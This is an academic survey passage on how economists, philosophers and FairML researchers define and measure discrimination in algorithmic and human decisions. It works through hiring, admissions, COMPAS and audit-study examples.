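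E[M | W = 1, A = a] = E[M | W = 1] for every group a

This condition requires the average merit of the people hired to be the same in every group. If merit, M, can only be 0 or 1, the condition is the predictive parity described in the first section. Economists call this comparison a "hit-rate test" and use it to look for taste-based discrimination.

Suppose M is 0 or 1, and the employer predicts it perfectly and is free to maximise profit. Everyone hired then has M = 1, so the average M among those hired is 1 in every group, which satisfies predictive parity. Kasy and Abebe conclude that such an employer is fair by definition, however unequal the results. They prove a parallel result for the condition that equally deserving people have equal chances, which includes equal opportunity.

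A footnote in the paper identifies two exceptions to their argument about FairML. Definitions of disparate impact, which are closely related to demographic parity, do not refer to merit. Individual fairness refers to merit but not to groups.

### A perfect selector and a nephew

Suppose groups a and b each have 100 applicants. Because group a went to better schools, 60 of its applicants are qualified, compared with 30 in group b. A perfect selector accepts exactly the qualified people. Equal opportunity and predictive parity both hold, as in the earlier schooling example. But the acceptance rates are 60% and 30%, so demographic parity fails by 30 percentage points.

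Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, describes the general form of this case and its reverse. In the reverse case, the selector accepts every qualified applicant and adds enough unqualified applicants from group b to equalise the acceptance rates. With these numbers it would add 30, and 60% of each group would get in. But an unqualified applicant from group b would have a 43% chance of acceptance (30 out of 70), while an unqualified applicant from group a would have none.

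In the first section's table, favouritism went undetected because the firm promoted equally many relatives from both groups. A single favour within one group can also leave every group rate unchanged. Suppose there are only 60 places, and the selector accepts two-thirds of the qualified people in each group, 40 from a and 20 from b. A manager then takes a place from one candidate in group a and gives it to his nephew, a weaker but qualified candidate from the same group. The selector still accepts 40 of group a's 100 applicants and 40 of its 60 qualified applicants, and everyone accepted is still qualified.

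If the nephew were unqualified, the share of group a's qualified applicants who got in would fall only slightly, from 67% to 65%, and matching favours in group b could hide the change. The effect would also be small, and could be hidden in the same way, if the firm measured merit on a finer scale and compared averages.

### How a fairer algorithm can increase inequality

Kasy and Abebe object that the leading definitions of fairness accept any inequality that merit explains, consider only how the algorithm itself treats people, and ignore inequality within groups. For each of these three objections, they construct a case in which a change satisfies predictive parity but makes people's outcomes less equal.

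In the case about merit, an employer can't tell which candidates are qualified but would profit from hiring even an average member of the weaker group, so the employer hires everyone. If 60% of group a and 30% of group b are qualified, the people hired from group a have higher average merit, so predictive parity fails even though everyone has a job. If the employer then gets a perfect test and hires only qualified people, predictive parity is satisfied, but 40% of group a and 70% of group b are out of work. The calculation doesn't depend on why fewer people in group b are qualified.

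Kasy and Abebe use the example of a hiring subsidy to show why it matters what happens outside the algorithm. The subsidy is for hiring people from a disadvantaged group, b. Half of each group is qualified, and everyone in group a has another advantage worth as much as a job, such as inherited wealth. With the subsidy, the employer hires all of group b and the qualified half of group a, so everyone has a job, the other advantage, or both. Without it, the employer hires only qualified people and satisfies predictive parity, but the unqualified half of group b has neither.

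Inequality within a group can grow when a law requires predictive parity. Suppose group a has four workers whose merit is 1, 1, 2 and 2, group b has four whose merit is 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each worker costs 0.7 to employ. The employer at first hires everyone except the person with merit 0. The average merit of those hired is then 1.5 in group a and 2 in group b, but the law requires the averages to be equal. The cheapest way to comply is to stop hiring the two weaker workers in group a, which raises that group's average to 2. Those two lose their jobs, and nobody in group b gains one. Hiring all eight would also comply but would cost slightly more.

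| Change | Average merit of people hired from a and b, before | After | Variance of everyone's outcomes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 0.6, 0.3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.2 |
| End of the subsidy | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| Law requiring predictive parity | 1.5, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.2, 1.6 |

Variance measures spread, so a higher variance means more inequality. These cases prove that fairness, in this narrow sense, can conflict with equality. They do not show how often that happens, because Kasy and Abebe chose the numbers to produce a conflict.

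They also made the comparison with real records from COMPAS, a score that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. They treated a score above 4 as the decision, reoffending within two years as M, and time in jail as the outcome that matters to defendants. Reoffending isn't merit in the ordinary sense, but it has the same place in the formula. They then compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives, one that lowered black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' scores by a point, and one that predicted reoffending perfectly.

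Among defendants scored above 4, the share who went on to reoffend differed between black and white defendants by 12 percentage points with the racial adjustment, 4 points with the actual scores, and zero with perfect prediction. Predictive parity therefore improved at each step, but the estimated gap in average jail time was wider with the actual scores (23 or 24 days) than with the adjustment (about 12 days).

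In Kasy and Abebe's figures, the racial gap grew only at the first step. Perfect prediction left it at about 23 days, although they write that inequality between the races, as well as within them, increased at each step. Inequality between individuals increased sharply, with the range covered by the middle half of defendants growing from 25 days to 60. All these estimates assume that no unrecorded factor affected both a defendant's score and time in jail. Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, a set of slides about the same work, call that assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration".

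### The economist and the auditor

Kasy's later review begins with two imaginary disputes. In the first, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to profits. The algorithm passes over two black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that she is more likely to have children and he to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, because it is maximising profits as intended.

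In the second dispute, a university predicts applicants' grades and sets different cut-offs for different demographic groups, partly to correct the under-representation of minority students. A white applicant called John complains after the university turns him down. An auditor concludes that the algorithm is biased because it treats people with the same predicted grades differently.

Both experts accept unequal treatment if it serves the decision-maker's objective, which is profit in one case and student grades in the other. Kasy thinks researchers should instead study how decisions affect people's welfare, usually giving more weight to improvements for people who are worse off. The economist would then have to consider what losing a promotion does to Lakisha and Jamal, and the auditor what a university place does for the students admitted under the lower cut-off. Kasy notes that Small and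 Pager's broad sociological idea of discrimination is close to this idea of unequal welfare.

The review also claims that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests. The supporting theorem is sound but narrower than this claim. If a firm rejects no more than 2% of qualified people in any group, the groups' acceptance rates among qualified people can't differ by more than two percentage points. Kasy proves a more general result, in which the possible gap shrinks as profits approach those of a firm that could see everyone's true merit. Real firms can't see true merit, and a firm that makes the best use of poor information may still violate the fairness criteria.

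The review illustrates this with police who search a car if they think it is more likely than not to contain drugs. Among the cars that look suspicious, all of those driven by one group contain drugs, compared with three-quarters of those driven by the other. Searching every suspicious car is the best policy for the police, but the success rates differ by 25 points, so predictive parity fails. A similar problem arose with the earlier promotion test, which was noisier for group b. Requiring equal opportunity there could help good candidates whom the test misjudged but cost the firm money, so the criterion can conflict with the firm's interests.

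The two papers also use terms differently, so some of the confusion over vocabulary does not come from differences between fields. Kasy and Abebe list statistical discrimination as one way to violate fairness, while Kasy writes in the review that the leading definitions of fairness are consistent with it, because an employer who uses group averages to predict better is still maximising profit. In the 2020 paper, "balance for the positive class" means that equally deserving people have equal chances of acceptance, but in the 2024 review it means predictive parity.

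These formal results cannot settle whether the 30-point gap left by the perfect selector is unfair, because the answer depends on a moral premise. When base rates differ, a perfect selector satisfies equal opportunity and violates demographic parity. Someone who believes that people should not lose jobs because of schools they did not choose could conclude that the selector wrongs group b, while someone who believes that an employer owes applicants only an accurate judgement could conclude that it wrongs nobody. Kasy's welfare approach also requires moral decisions about whose welfare counts, how to measure it, and how much extra weight to give people who are badly off. Kasy asks, for example, whether future generations and animals should count.

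Defenders of the narrower approach can reply that a decision-maker is responsible only for its own decisions. The firm did not run the schools, and one employer can do little about inequality in a whole country. Kasy and Abebe's own method for auditing algorithms reflects this limit. It multiplies an algorithm's estimated effect by the share of the population that the algorithm reaches, so the result for a small firm would be close to zero. The reply is weaker for a government that both funds the schools and selects the staff of its agencies. And if every institution makes this argument, nobody compensates the people who went to bad schools.

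Another reply is that merit may be the right standard for some jobs. Patients want a hospital to choose the most skilful surgeon, whatever caused the differences in skill, so they share the hospital's objective. Experiments can test whether people in general accept inequality based on merit, but not whether they are right to accept it.

"Merit" is also a misleading name for M, because the same formulas can describe allocation by need. In one of Kasy's examples, a medical provider offers preventive care to the people most likely to develop chronic illness. Treating equally ill people equally then applies Deutsch's need principle across groups. Kasy also cites a health algorithm that gave black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, because it used past health costs to estimate need. Using actual health as M and comparing the groups reveals that error. The objection to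 merit is therefore strongest when an institution uses its own profits as M and then calls the result fair.

### Inferring the deserved decision

FairML researchers have also tried to take desert, or what people deserve, more seriously. Gajane and Pechenizkiy pointed out in 2017 that demographic parity doesn't require a selector to choose the most qualified people within each group. They suggested developing formulas for the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's equality of resources, under which people's rewards may depend on their choices but not on circumstances they didn't choose. That principle would require correcting the perfect selector's treatment of the badly schooled applicants. But separating choices from circumstances takes a lot of information, which makes the idea hard to express mathematically.

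Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, go further. They give each person a hidden "desert decision", Y*, which is the decision that person deserves because of their actions, efforts or abilities. Y is now the decision somebody actually made. The degree of unfairness is the probability that the two differ:

θ = P(Y ≠ Y*)

This definition does not mention groups. Applied to the firm's promotions, it would count both the nephew's undeserved success and his colleague's undeserved loss. Zhang and colleagues say that denying somebody a deserved favourable decision can be interpreted as discrimination, and that granting an undeserved one suggests preferential treatment. On that reading, the colleague suffered discrimination even if she and the nephew belong to the same group. Most of the social scientists quoted earlier would disagree.

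Nobody can observe Y*, so the method needs assumptions, and these reintroduce group membership. The first is that the deserved decision does not depend on the sensitive attribute once the other relevant characteristics are known. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't enough to define desert, since a coin flip would also satisfy it. They also allow a decision-maker who believes a disadvantaged group deserves extra support to specify how much. That amount is a moral judgement, so it can't be estimated from the data.

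The second assumption is that nobody in the disadvantaged group gets more than they deserve and nobody in the advantaged group gets less. The definition of unfairness covers favouritism within a group, but with this assumption, the standard version of the method rules out the colleague's loss if she and the nephew are both in the advantaged group, and the nephew's gain if they are both in the disadvantaged group. Researchers can relax the assumption, but they then have to supply the rates of such cases themselves.

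The last main assumption requires a variable, such as the quality of a résumé, that affects what people deserve but not how unfairly employers treat those who deserve the same decision. Some invented numbers show how this makes the hidden quantities calculable. Suppose employers call back 12% of disadvantaged applicants with weak résumés and 30% of those with strong ones. For advantaged applicants, the rates are 28% and 55%. Only one combination fits all four rates:

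- 20% of applicants with weak résumés and 50% of those with strong ones deserve a call.
- Employers ignore 40% of the deserving people in the disadvantaged group, which reduces 20% to 12% and 50% to 30%.
- They call 10% of the undeserving people in the advantaged group, which raises 20% to 28% and 50% to 55%.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an American experiment in which researchers sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the unfairness to discrimination against black applicants and little to preferential treatment of white ones. In one cluster of 100 to 200 applicants, almost all seeking jobs as sales representatives, they estimated that employers would turn away about 60% of deserving applicants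 with black-sounding names.

The estimate of θ was 1.61%, about half the 3.2-point gap in callback rates. The experimenters randomly assigned each kind of name to half the résumés, so under the method's assumptions θ must equal half the gap. If an employer ignored the best résumé and called a friend's son with the same kind of name, the gap would not change. The method can help locate discrimination in particular occupations, but in this experiment its overall measure of undeserved decisions is a comparison between two groups.

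## Arguments and models about social context

Even a perfect measure of merit would not explain why 60 applicants from one group were qualified and only 30 from the other. In that example the reason was schooling, which the firm had no control over. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people whose circumstances hold them back can suffer an injustice even if nobody they deal with treats them badly.

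### A housing search with nobody to blame

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) describes Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her run-down building in the city to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move. Most homes near the mall are family houses, and the few flats are very expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on a car. Then she learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

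Nobody in this story has to be prejudiced, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help. Young does not think Sandy is at fault, because she has a steady job and keeps to the rules. The shortage of cheap housing comes from the ordinary decisions of buyers, lenders, developers, planners and many others. It is predictable in a city with a healthy market economy and little large-scale non-profit building, so Sandy's situation is not sheer bad luck either.

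Young calls this structural injustice. By "structure" she means the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that earlier actions left behind and that limit what people can do now. Planners once chose where to put highways and railway lines, and those choices still affect who can get to work. When people move to the suburbs because others think the suburbs are better, they help bring good schools and shops there, and the neighbourhoods they leave become poorer. A disadvantage that began with prejudice can therefore continue after the prejudiced people have gone.

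The later paper *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) defines structural injustice as a situation in which the combined operation of institutions puts "large categories of persons" under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power or abundant resources. The theory therefore covers groups as well as individuals. But a category may be, for example, low-income tenants, which FairML datasets rarely treat as a sensitive attribute. A comparison by race would count Sandy among the advantaged, though one by sex might pick up part of her problem if single mothers are over-represented among poor tenants.

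The theory also applies to the firm's defence that it didn't run the schools. Young would agree that a firm that merely took part in an unjust structure is not to blame in the way a wrongdoer is, but she holds that everyone whose actions contribute to the structure has some responsibility to help change it.

Young admits that some people would dispute whether Sandy suffers an injustice at all, and for most of the lecture she assumes that Sandy does. Somebody who thinks that every injustice needs a wrongdoer could call Sandy's situation a misfortune instead. In their introduction to a collection of essays on structural injustice, Browne and McKeown write of "a great deal of confusion" about the term's meaning and list its relation to discrimination among the open questions.

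Some scholars prefer to use the word "discrimination" more broadly. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives an example in which discrimination by the police leaves more black people with criminal records. An employer who applies the same rule about records to everybody then rejects more black applicants than equally qualified white ones. The economists call this result systemic discrimination. Their example still depends on earlier discrimination by the police, whereas Sandy's story does not need a discriminator. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, go further and judge an algorithm by whether its use worsens or reduces existing racial inequality, whatever anyone intended. They call the harmful cases discrimination.

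### Measuring places as well as people

FairML researchers have trouble detecting such cases because, according to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), they usually limit their analysis to "isolated decision points". Tang and colleagues, who distinguish unfairness from discrimination in their appendix, propose broadening the analysis by measuring the places and institutions around people.

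They define a sensitive attribute as an intrinsic attribute of an individual that law, ethics or social norms recognise as deserving protection. A social determinant, by contrast, must satisfy three conditions. It describes a context that several people share, such as a neighbourhood or a school. Social forces, such as policy or investment, substantially shape how it varies between contexts. And if researchers calculate it by summing or averaging over individuals, they must use boundaries that do not derive from those individuals' characteristics.

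The last condition matters for redlining, the American practice of marking out districts, partly by the race of their residents, to guide mortgage lending. Tang and colleagues classify five variables as follows:

| Variable | How they classify it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant's race | Sensitive attribute | It belongs to a person, not to a shared context |
| A zip code | Only a proxy for social determinants | It labels an area without measuring any condition there |
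| Racial composition of a redlined district | Proxy for a sensitive attribute | The mapmakers used race to draw the boundary |
| Racial composition of a zip code area | Social determinant | Postal routes, not race, set the boundary |
| A zip code area's school funding per pupil | Social determinant | Policy shapes it, and postal routes set the boundary |

A government can improve the funding of the schools in a zip code, but not the zip code itself. The two rows on racial composition are less convincing because the same kind of figure changes category depending on who drew the boundary and why. In a segregated city, a postal area may reveal a resident's race almost as well as a redlined district does.

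Researchers often cannot check for such influences because their datasets lack the necessary information. Adult, a census dataset that many FairML papers use as a standard test, contains no addresses. Folktables, a newer tool for making similar datasets, includes addresses only in its task about travel time.

### Two regions and a racial quota

Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to argue that a correction for race alone can create new injustice. Applicants come from a rich region or a poor one, and belong to a minority or a majority. There are four assumptions:

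- The minority is smaller than the majority overall, but makes up a larger part of the poor region than of the rich one.
- Within each region, race makes no difference to how well prepared applicants are.
- Whatever score one picks, at least as large a share of applicants reach it in the rich region as in the poor one.
- A selective college has fewer places than applicants and admits those who reach a cutoff score.

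The college reserves places for the minority. The symbol η (eta) is the size of this quota relative to the minority's share of applicants, so η = 1 is a proportional quota.

To illustrate the theorem with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places. The poor region has 100 minority and 300 majority applicants, and the rich region has 100 minority and 500 majority applicants. A proportional quota would reserve 20 places for minority applicants. With η = 1.5, the college reserves 30 and leaves 70 for the majority, so it admits 15% of minority applicants and 8.75% of majority applicants.

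In the derivation, each of these percentages applies in both regions, so the college takes the top 15% of minority applicants from the rich region and the top 8.75% of majority applicants from the poor region. Suppose 8.75% of the poor region's applicants score 76 or more. If 12% of the rich region's applicants reach 76, the college must go below 76 to admit 15% of that region's minority applicants. A majority applicant from the poor region then needs a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region. If 18% reach 76 instead, the minority applicant from the rich region needs the higher score.

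The theorem states this in general. Majority applicants from the poor region are certain to face the stricter cutoff of the two unless, at some score s,

F_rich(s) / F_poor(s) ≥ η × N_maj / (N_maj − (η − 1) × N_min)

where F(s) is the share of a region's applicants who score s or more, and N_maj and N_min are the total numbers of majority and minority applicants. With the invented numbers, the right-hand side is 1.71, which is also 15% divided by 8.75%. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the order reverses, because the ratio may be high enough only at scores far from the cutoffs.

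Tang and colleagues call the result a paradox. The quota is more likely to do this harm as the regions become more equal, or as the quota gets bigger. Doubling the minority's proportional share (η = 2) would raise the right-hand side to 2.67.

The paradox depends on admitting the same percentage from each region. A racial quota fixes only the total number of minority students, and many combinations of regional cutoffs would produce that total. By choosing equal percentages, Tang and colleagues in effect add a preference for the poor region, since its applicants get in with lower scores than applicants of the same race from the rich region. A college with only a racial quota would more naturally set one cutoff for each racial group.

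To compare the two rules, suppose 15%, 10% and 5% of the poor region's applicants reach scores of 70, 75 and 80, and that 20% and 11% of the rich region's applicants reach 75 and 80. Filling in the scores between and just above these gives the following approximate cutoffs:

| How the college fills the quota | Minority, poor region | Minority, rich region | Majority, poor region | Majority, rich region |
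|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage from each region | 70 | 78 | 76 | 81 |
| One cutoff for each racial group | 75 | 75 | 80 | 80 |

With one cutoff for each group, a majority applicant from the poor region needs 80, while a minority applicant from the rich region needs 75. The same happens with any quota above the minority's proportional share, however unequal the regions are, so the theorem's condition no longer matters and the paradox disappears. With a proportional quota, regional inequality can even cause the harm. Both groups would face the same cutoff if the regions were equal, but when the regions differ, the minority's cutoff falls below the majority's because a larger share of the minority lives in the poor region.

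Racial quotas still face an older objection, that they leave poor majority applicants to compete with rich ones for fewer places. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, the model also leaves out racial discrimination inside schools, which such a quota might be partly meant to correct. The policy is now hypothetical in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled out strict racial quotas in 1978 and effectively banned race-conscious admissions in 2023.

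Tang and colleagues also model two alternatives. In the first, a holistic review, the college treats minority applicants' scores as somewhat higher than they are. Minority applicants from the rich region gain more from this than those from the poor region if places are scarce, the boost is moderate, and scores follow a particular family of curves. The second is a plan like the one in Texas, which guarantees university places to students in the top 10% of their high-school class. This moves places from the rich region to the poor one without regard to race. In the invented example, a single cutoff would give the poor region about 24 of the 100 places, while taking the top 10% from each region would give it 40.

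### Incomes and mammograms

Tang and colleagues linked 2023 US census records to the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks places by socio-economic disadvantage. The records covered areas of California with at least 100,000 residents each. Among African American women, a group that FairML researchers would define by race and sex together, the median income was $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived.

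Women of the same race can therefore be in very different positions. The figures do not show that the areas caused the difference, because richer people can afford to move to better areas, and any index of disadvantage is likely to correlate closely with income. The comparison also doesn't adjust for age, education or working hours.

A second analysis of census data is more relevant to FairML's methods. Tang and colleagues trained six models to predict income, then adjusted them to come as close as possible to demographic parity between races. For a simple model that did not use the deprivation index, the adjustment reduced the largest racial gap in favourable predictions from 13 percentage points to about 1. But the adjusted model had a gap of 11 points within the most deprived areas, compared with less than 1 point in the least deprived. In five of the six adjusted models, the racial gap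 was widest in the most deprived areas. An auditor who looked only at the overall figures would have missed this. Because the hidden gap is also between races, the finding supports comparing races within places more than it supports looking beyond race.

The example from medicine does not have that limitation. It uses about 54,000 breast-cancer screening records from around 45,000 patients at OSF HealthCare, an American hospital network, between 2012 and 2022. White women in the most deprived quarter of the index's range had their first screening more than three years later on average than white women in the least deprived quarter, and the difference in medians was nearly five years. The network used the same screening guideline everywhere. Tang and colleagues suggest poor transport and poor access to care as possible reasons. A comparison by race and sex could not show this gap, because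 all these women are in the same group.

They then simulated what earlier screening might achieve. They created 100,000 imaginary people in each region, aged 20 to 99, and used national rates to decide whether and when each developed cancer. They then allocated 10,000 first screenings and counted an early detection if a person was screened at or before the age her cancer began, which assumes reliable repeat screenings afterwards. When all the screenings went to the poor region, the average over 500 runs was 1,367 early detections with that region's existing pattern of ages at first screening and 1,461 with the rich region's pattern, an increase of about 7%.

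The direction of this result is unsurprising, because earlier screening is more likely to come before a cancer begins. The simulation roughly estimates the benefit under its assumptions, but it does not show how to get women screened earlier. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the simulation as evidence of what causes the delay.

### Is a neighbourhood just another sensitive attribute?

A FairML researcher could reply that none of this needs new methods, since one can use neighbourhood as A and run the usual comparisons. Tang and colleagues answer that the usual aim is to make a predictor's results equal across groups, while theirs is to find and change the conditions that produced the inequality. Their answer is persuasive about remedies, since adjusting a model doesn't change a school's budget. But the objection is largely right about the calculations. One of their own proposals,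 "Social Determinant Parity", is a counterpart of demographic parity that compares outcomes between more and less deprived areas. It would detect disadvantages that people of all races share, but it would miss the nephew's promotion, as a comparison by race does.

Another objection is that causal methods already cover social context. If a researcher estimates all the effects of a person's race, the estimate includes the effects of living in a poor neighbourhood. Tang and colleagues reply that this researcher is answering the wrong question, because the estimate does not show what would happen if the neighbourhood got a better clinic. Bad air and distant hospitals also harm people whatever their race. Tang and colleagues nevertheless see no conflict in principle between the two approaches and recommend using them together.

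*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) is more sympathetic to ordinary group comparisons. It argues that structural injustice is hard to detect by looking at individuals, and that group criteria can test for signs of it. On this view, the perfect selector's 30-point gap in acceptance rates between groups a and b is a useful warning about the schools, even if the selector made no errors. The warning works only if the groups in the data match the people whom the structure harms, and they didn't match in the case of the white women who got their first screening late.

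Using information about places can also harm racial groups. Kassam and Marino describe redlining as the use of neighbourhood, a seemingly neutral category, to discriminate by race. They also discuss car insurers that track where people drive. Somebody who commutes to a low-paid job through areas with a bad safety record may pay more, and in the United States the extra cost would fall disproportionately on black drivers.

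Tang and colleagues call the deliberate version of this "proxy laundering". They suggest that auditors measure how closely a social determinant correlates with race, recalculate it with different boundaries, and document how social forces shape it. They also suggest that organisations use it to examine whole systems, and to decide about individuals only with a clear written justification. A strict limit on correlation with race could exclude the conditions that most need attention, because school funding and air quality in segregated cities may correlate closely with race as a result of past discrimination. Tang and colleagues allow auditors to keep such a variable if they justify it, so the decision depends on the auditors' judgement.

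### What equal rates would leave untouched

Changing the groups does not help with wrongs that an institution does to everybody. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, an essay he completed in August 2025, Narayanan (2026) argues that FairML's focus on group disparities hides many of these wrongs. Narayanan, a computer scientist, wrote the FairML textbook with two colleagues and describes writing it as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

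Narayanan's main example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The journalists who made it famous reported that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that the journalists had found no racial disparity, and notes that courts would still be locking people up before trial for crimes they might commit. Some legal scholars object that this fails to treat defendants as responsible agents, and defendants may be unable to understand or challenge the score. Narayanan thinks the debate about race has crowded out the debate about whether to detain people this way at all, though he doesn't argue that such detention is always wrong.

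Numbers can inform that second debate too. He cites research in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short detention so harmful that, by the researchers' estimate, no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify it. The finding applies to defendants of any race.

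In another example, governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on the basis of faulty data and without giving them a chance to appeal. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 over a scandal involving such a system. If a system falsely accused the same share of every group and allowed no appeals, it could pass a comparison of error rates, but each person it accused would still have a grievance. The procedure would violate Leventhal's rules of accuracy and correctability.

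Narayanan also argues that an algorithm's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people once officials start using it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for black and white defendants. A perfectly even-handed score could have had the same result.

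In other cases people agree about the facts but disagree about what anyone is obliged to do. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in an eligible neighbourhood. Narayanan thinks the policy was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities. But he doubts that any fairness formula can settle how much of the country's past injustice one company should correct, and would leave that question to democratic politics.

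Other critics share some of these concerns. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) covers 58 critiques of FairML published between 2015 and 2021, and includes the objection that comparing racial groups can distract from whether a tool's purpose is fair. Weinberg selected self-described critiques, so her survey does not show how common the objection is in the field. Narayanan admits to using a "broad brush", and acknowledges that FairML researchers recognise the need for appeals and that one of the field's main conferences has "accountability" in its name.

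He also concedes that comparing groups has led to changes. Facebook changed how it delivers some advertisements, Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening program that was biased by gender, and British police revised a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these results, and says that institutions have generally been willing to act when the problem really was a discriminatory algorithm. The police case is also an example of what Tang and colleagues want, since the disparity was between places. Appeals have been much harder to win, partly because they require staff, and institutions often automate decisions to need fewer staff.

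## Studies that measure discrimination in real decisions

Somebody has to show that an institution treats people differently before public pressure can change it, and social scientists were doing this long before FairML existed. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, the US housing department pioneered the audit study in the 1970s to find out how sellers and landlords treated minority home-seekers. In an audit, researchers send people or applications that differ in race or sex to the same decision-makers and compare the responses. Their choices about what to hold constant and what to compare build a definition of discrimination into the result.

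### Bargaining for a car

*Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (Ayres and Siegelman, 1995) reports a well-known audit in which pairs of testers visited 153 randomly chosen dealerships in the Chicago area. Both testers in a pair bargained for the same model, usually within a few days of each other. One was always a white man, and the other was a black man, a black woman or a white woman.

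The researchers tried to make the testers alike in every other way. All 38 were between 28 and 32 years old, with three or four years of education after high school and, in the researchers' judgement, average looks. They wore similar "yuppie" sportswear and drove similar rented cars. Each memorised a script that began with a counteroffer equal to the dealer's estimated cost. At some dealerships the tester then kept splitting the difference, so if the tester had offered $10,000 and the dealer had asked for $12,000, the tester would offer $11,000. The testers did not know the study was about discrimination, or that another tester would visit the same dealer.

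The table gives the average profit that the dealers' offers would have earned them.

| Tester | Profit on first offer | Profit on final offer | Final gap from white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 | $92 |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $411 |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 |

Chance could easily explain the gap for white women, but not the gaps for black testers. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received was better than the final offer his partner got after bargaining.

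The dealers' motives are less clear. They made hostile remarks about race or sex in about 4% of the tests, which suggests dislike. But black testers did no better at minority-owned dealerships or with black salespeople. Other evidence suggests statistical discrimination, in which dealers used race and sex to guess how much a customer would pay. They opened at the full sticker price with 9% of the white men and 29% of the other testers. In a survey from that period, 61% of black respondents and 31% of white respondents believed that sticker prices were not negotiable, so dealers may have expected black customers not to haggle. Ayres and Siegelman lean towards this explanation, but conclude that a single theory may not be adequate. They call the price gap discrimination whatever the motive.

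Prices also varied a lot among the white men. The standard deviation of the dealers' final profit from them was $708, more than the average profit. Some of this variation must reflect differences between car models, but some white men probably got a bad price just because they met a stubborn salesman. That variation is noise in a study of discrimination, but a customer who paid too much because of it might well call it unfair.

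### A name on a résumé

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used fictitious résumés instead of testers. Zhang and colleagues later reanalysed this experiment to estimate undeserved decisions. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. They randomly gave one résumé of each strength a black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped any that people in public places in Chicago did not readily link to the expected race.

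In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names, an advantage worth roughly eight extra years of work experience. Better qualifications also helped applicants with white-sounding names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%. The rate for black-sounding names rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, which could be chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that neither taste-based nor statistical models of discrimination explained this pattern well. They suggest that some busy employers may stop reading when they see a black-sounding name.

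A name can also suggest social class. Among Massachusetts girls with the chosen names, about 92% of the white girls and 61% of the black girls had mothers who had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class rather than race, names associated with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race. They did not, but this is a weak test because the researchers sent only about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male name. Strictly speaking, according to a footnote, the experiment measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds.

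*Testing discrimination in practice* interprets most audits as tests of "blindness", meaning whether a decision-maker directly uses a sensitive attribute. This is close to the narrow social-science definition of discrimination. At the imaginary firm with five promotions, an audit could expose both the manager who disliked an ethnic group and the manager who relied on a group's average, though it would struggle to tell their motives apart. It would miss the noisy test and the unequal schools, because the researchers would give both groups equally good records. It would also miss the nephew, and Bertrand and Mullainathan list a similar weakness in their own experiment. They answered newspaper advertisements, so they could not study hiring through social networks, which is how many people find work.

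### Can a researcher change only race?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, the legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that no two candidates can be identical except for race. She holds that race is a system of social categories, which slavery, segregation and immigration law helped to create, and that it affects what other facts about a person mean. Her argument challenges the reasoning that race must have caused the difference in callbacks because Emily and Lakisha were otherwise identical.

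Her example is a high-school diploma. Black and white neighbourhoods in most large American cities have had schools of very different average quality, so an employer may read the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but that might also mean something different for a black applicant. Test scores reflect the environments in which people grew up, so making them the same on paper doesn't make them mean the same thing either.

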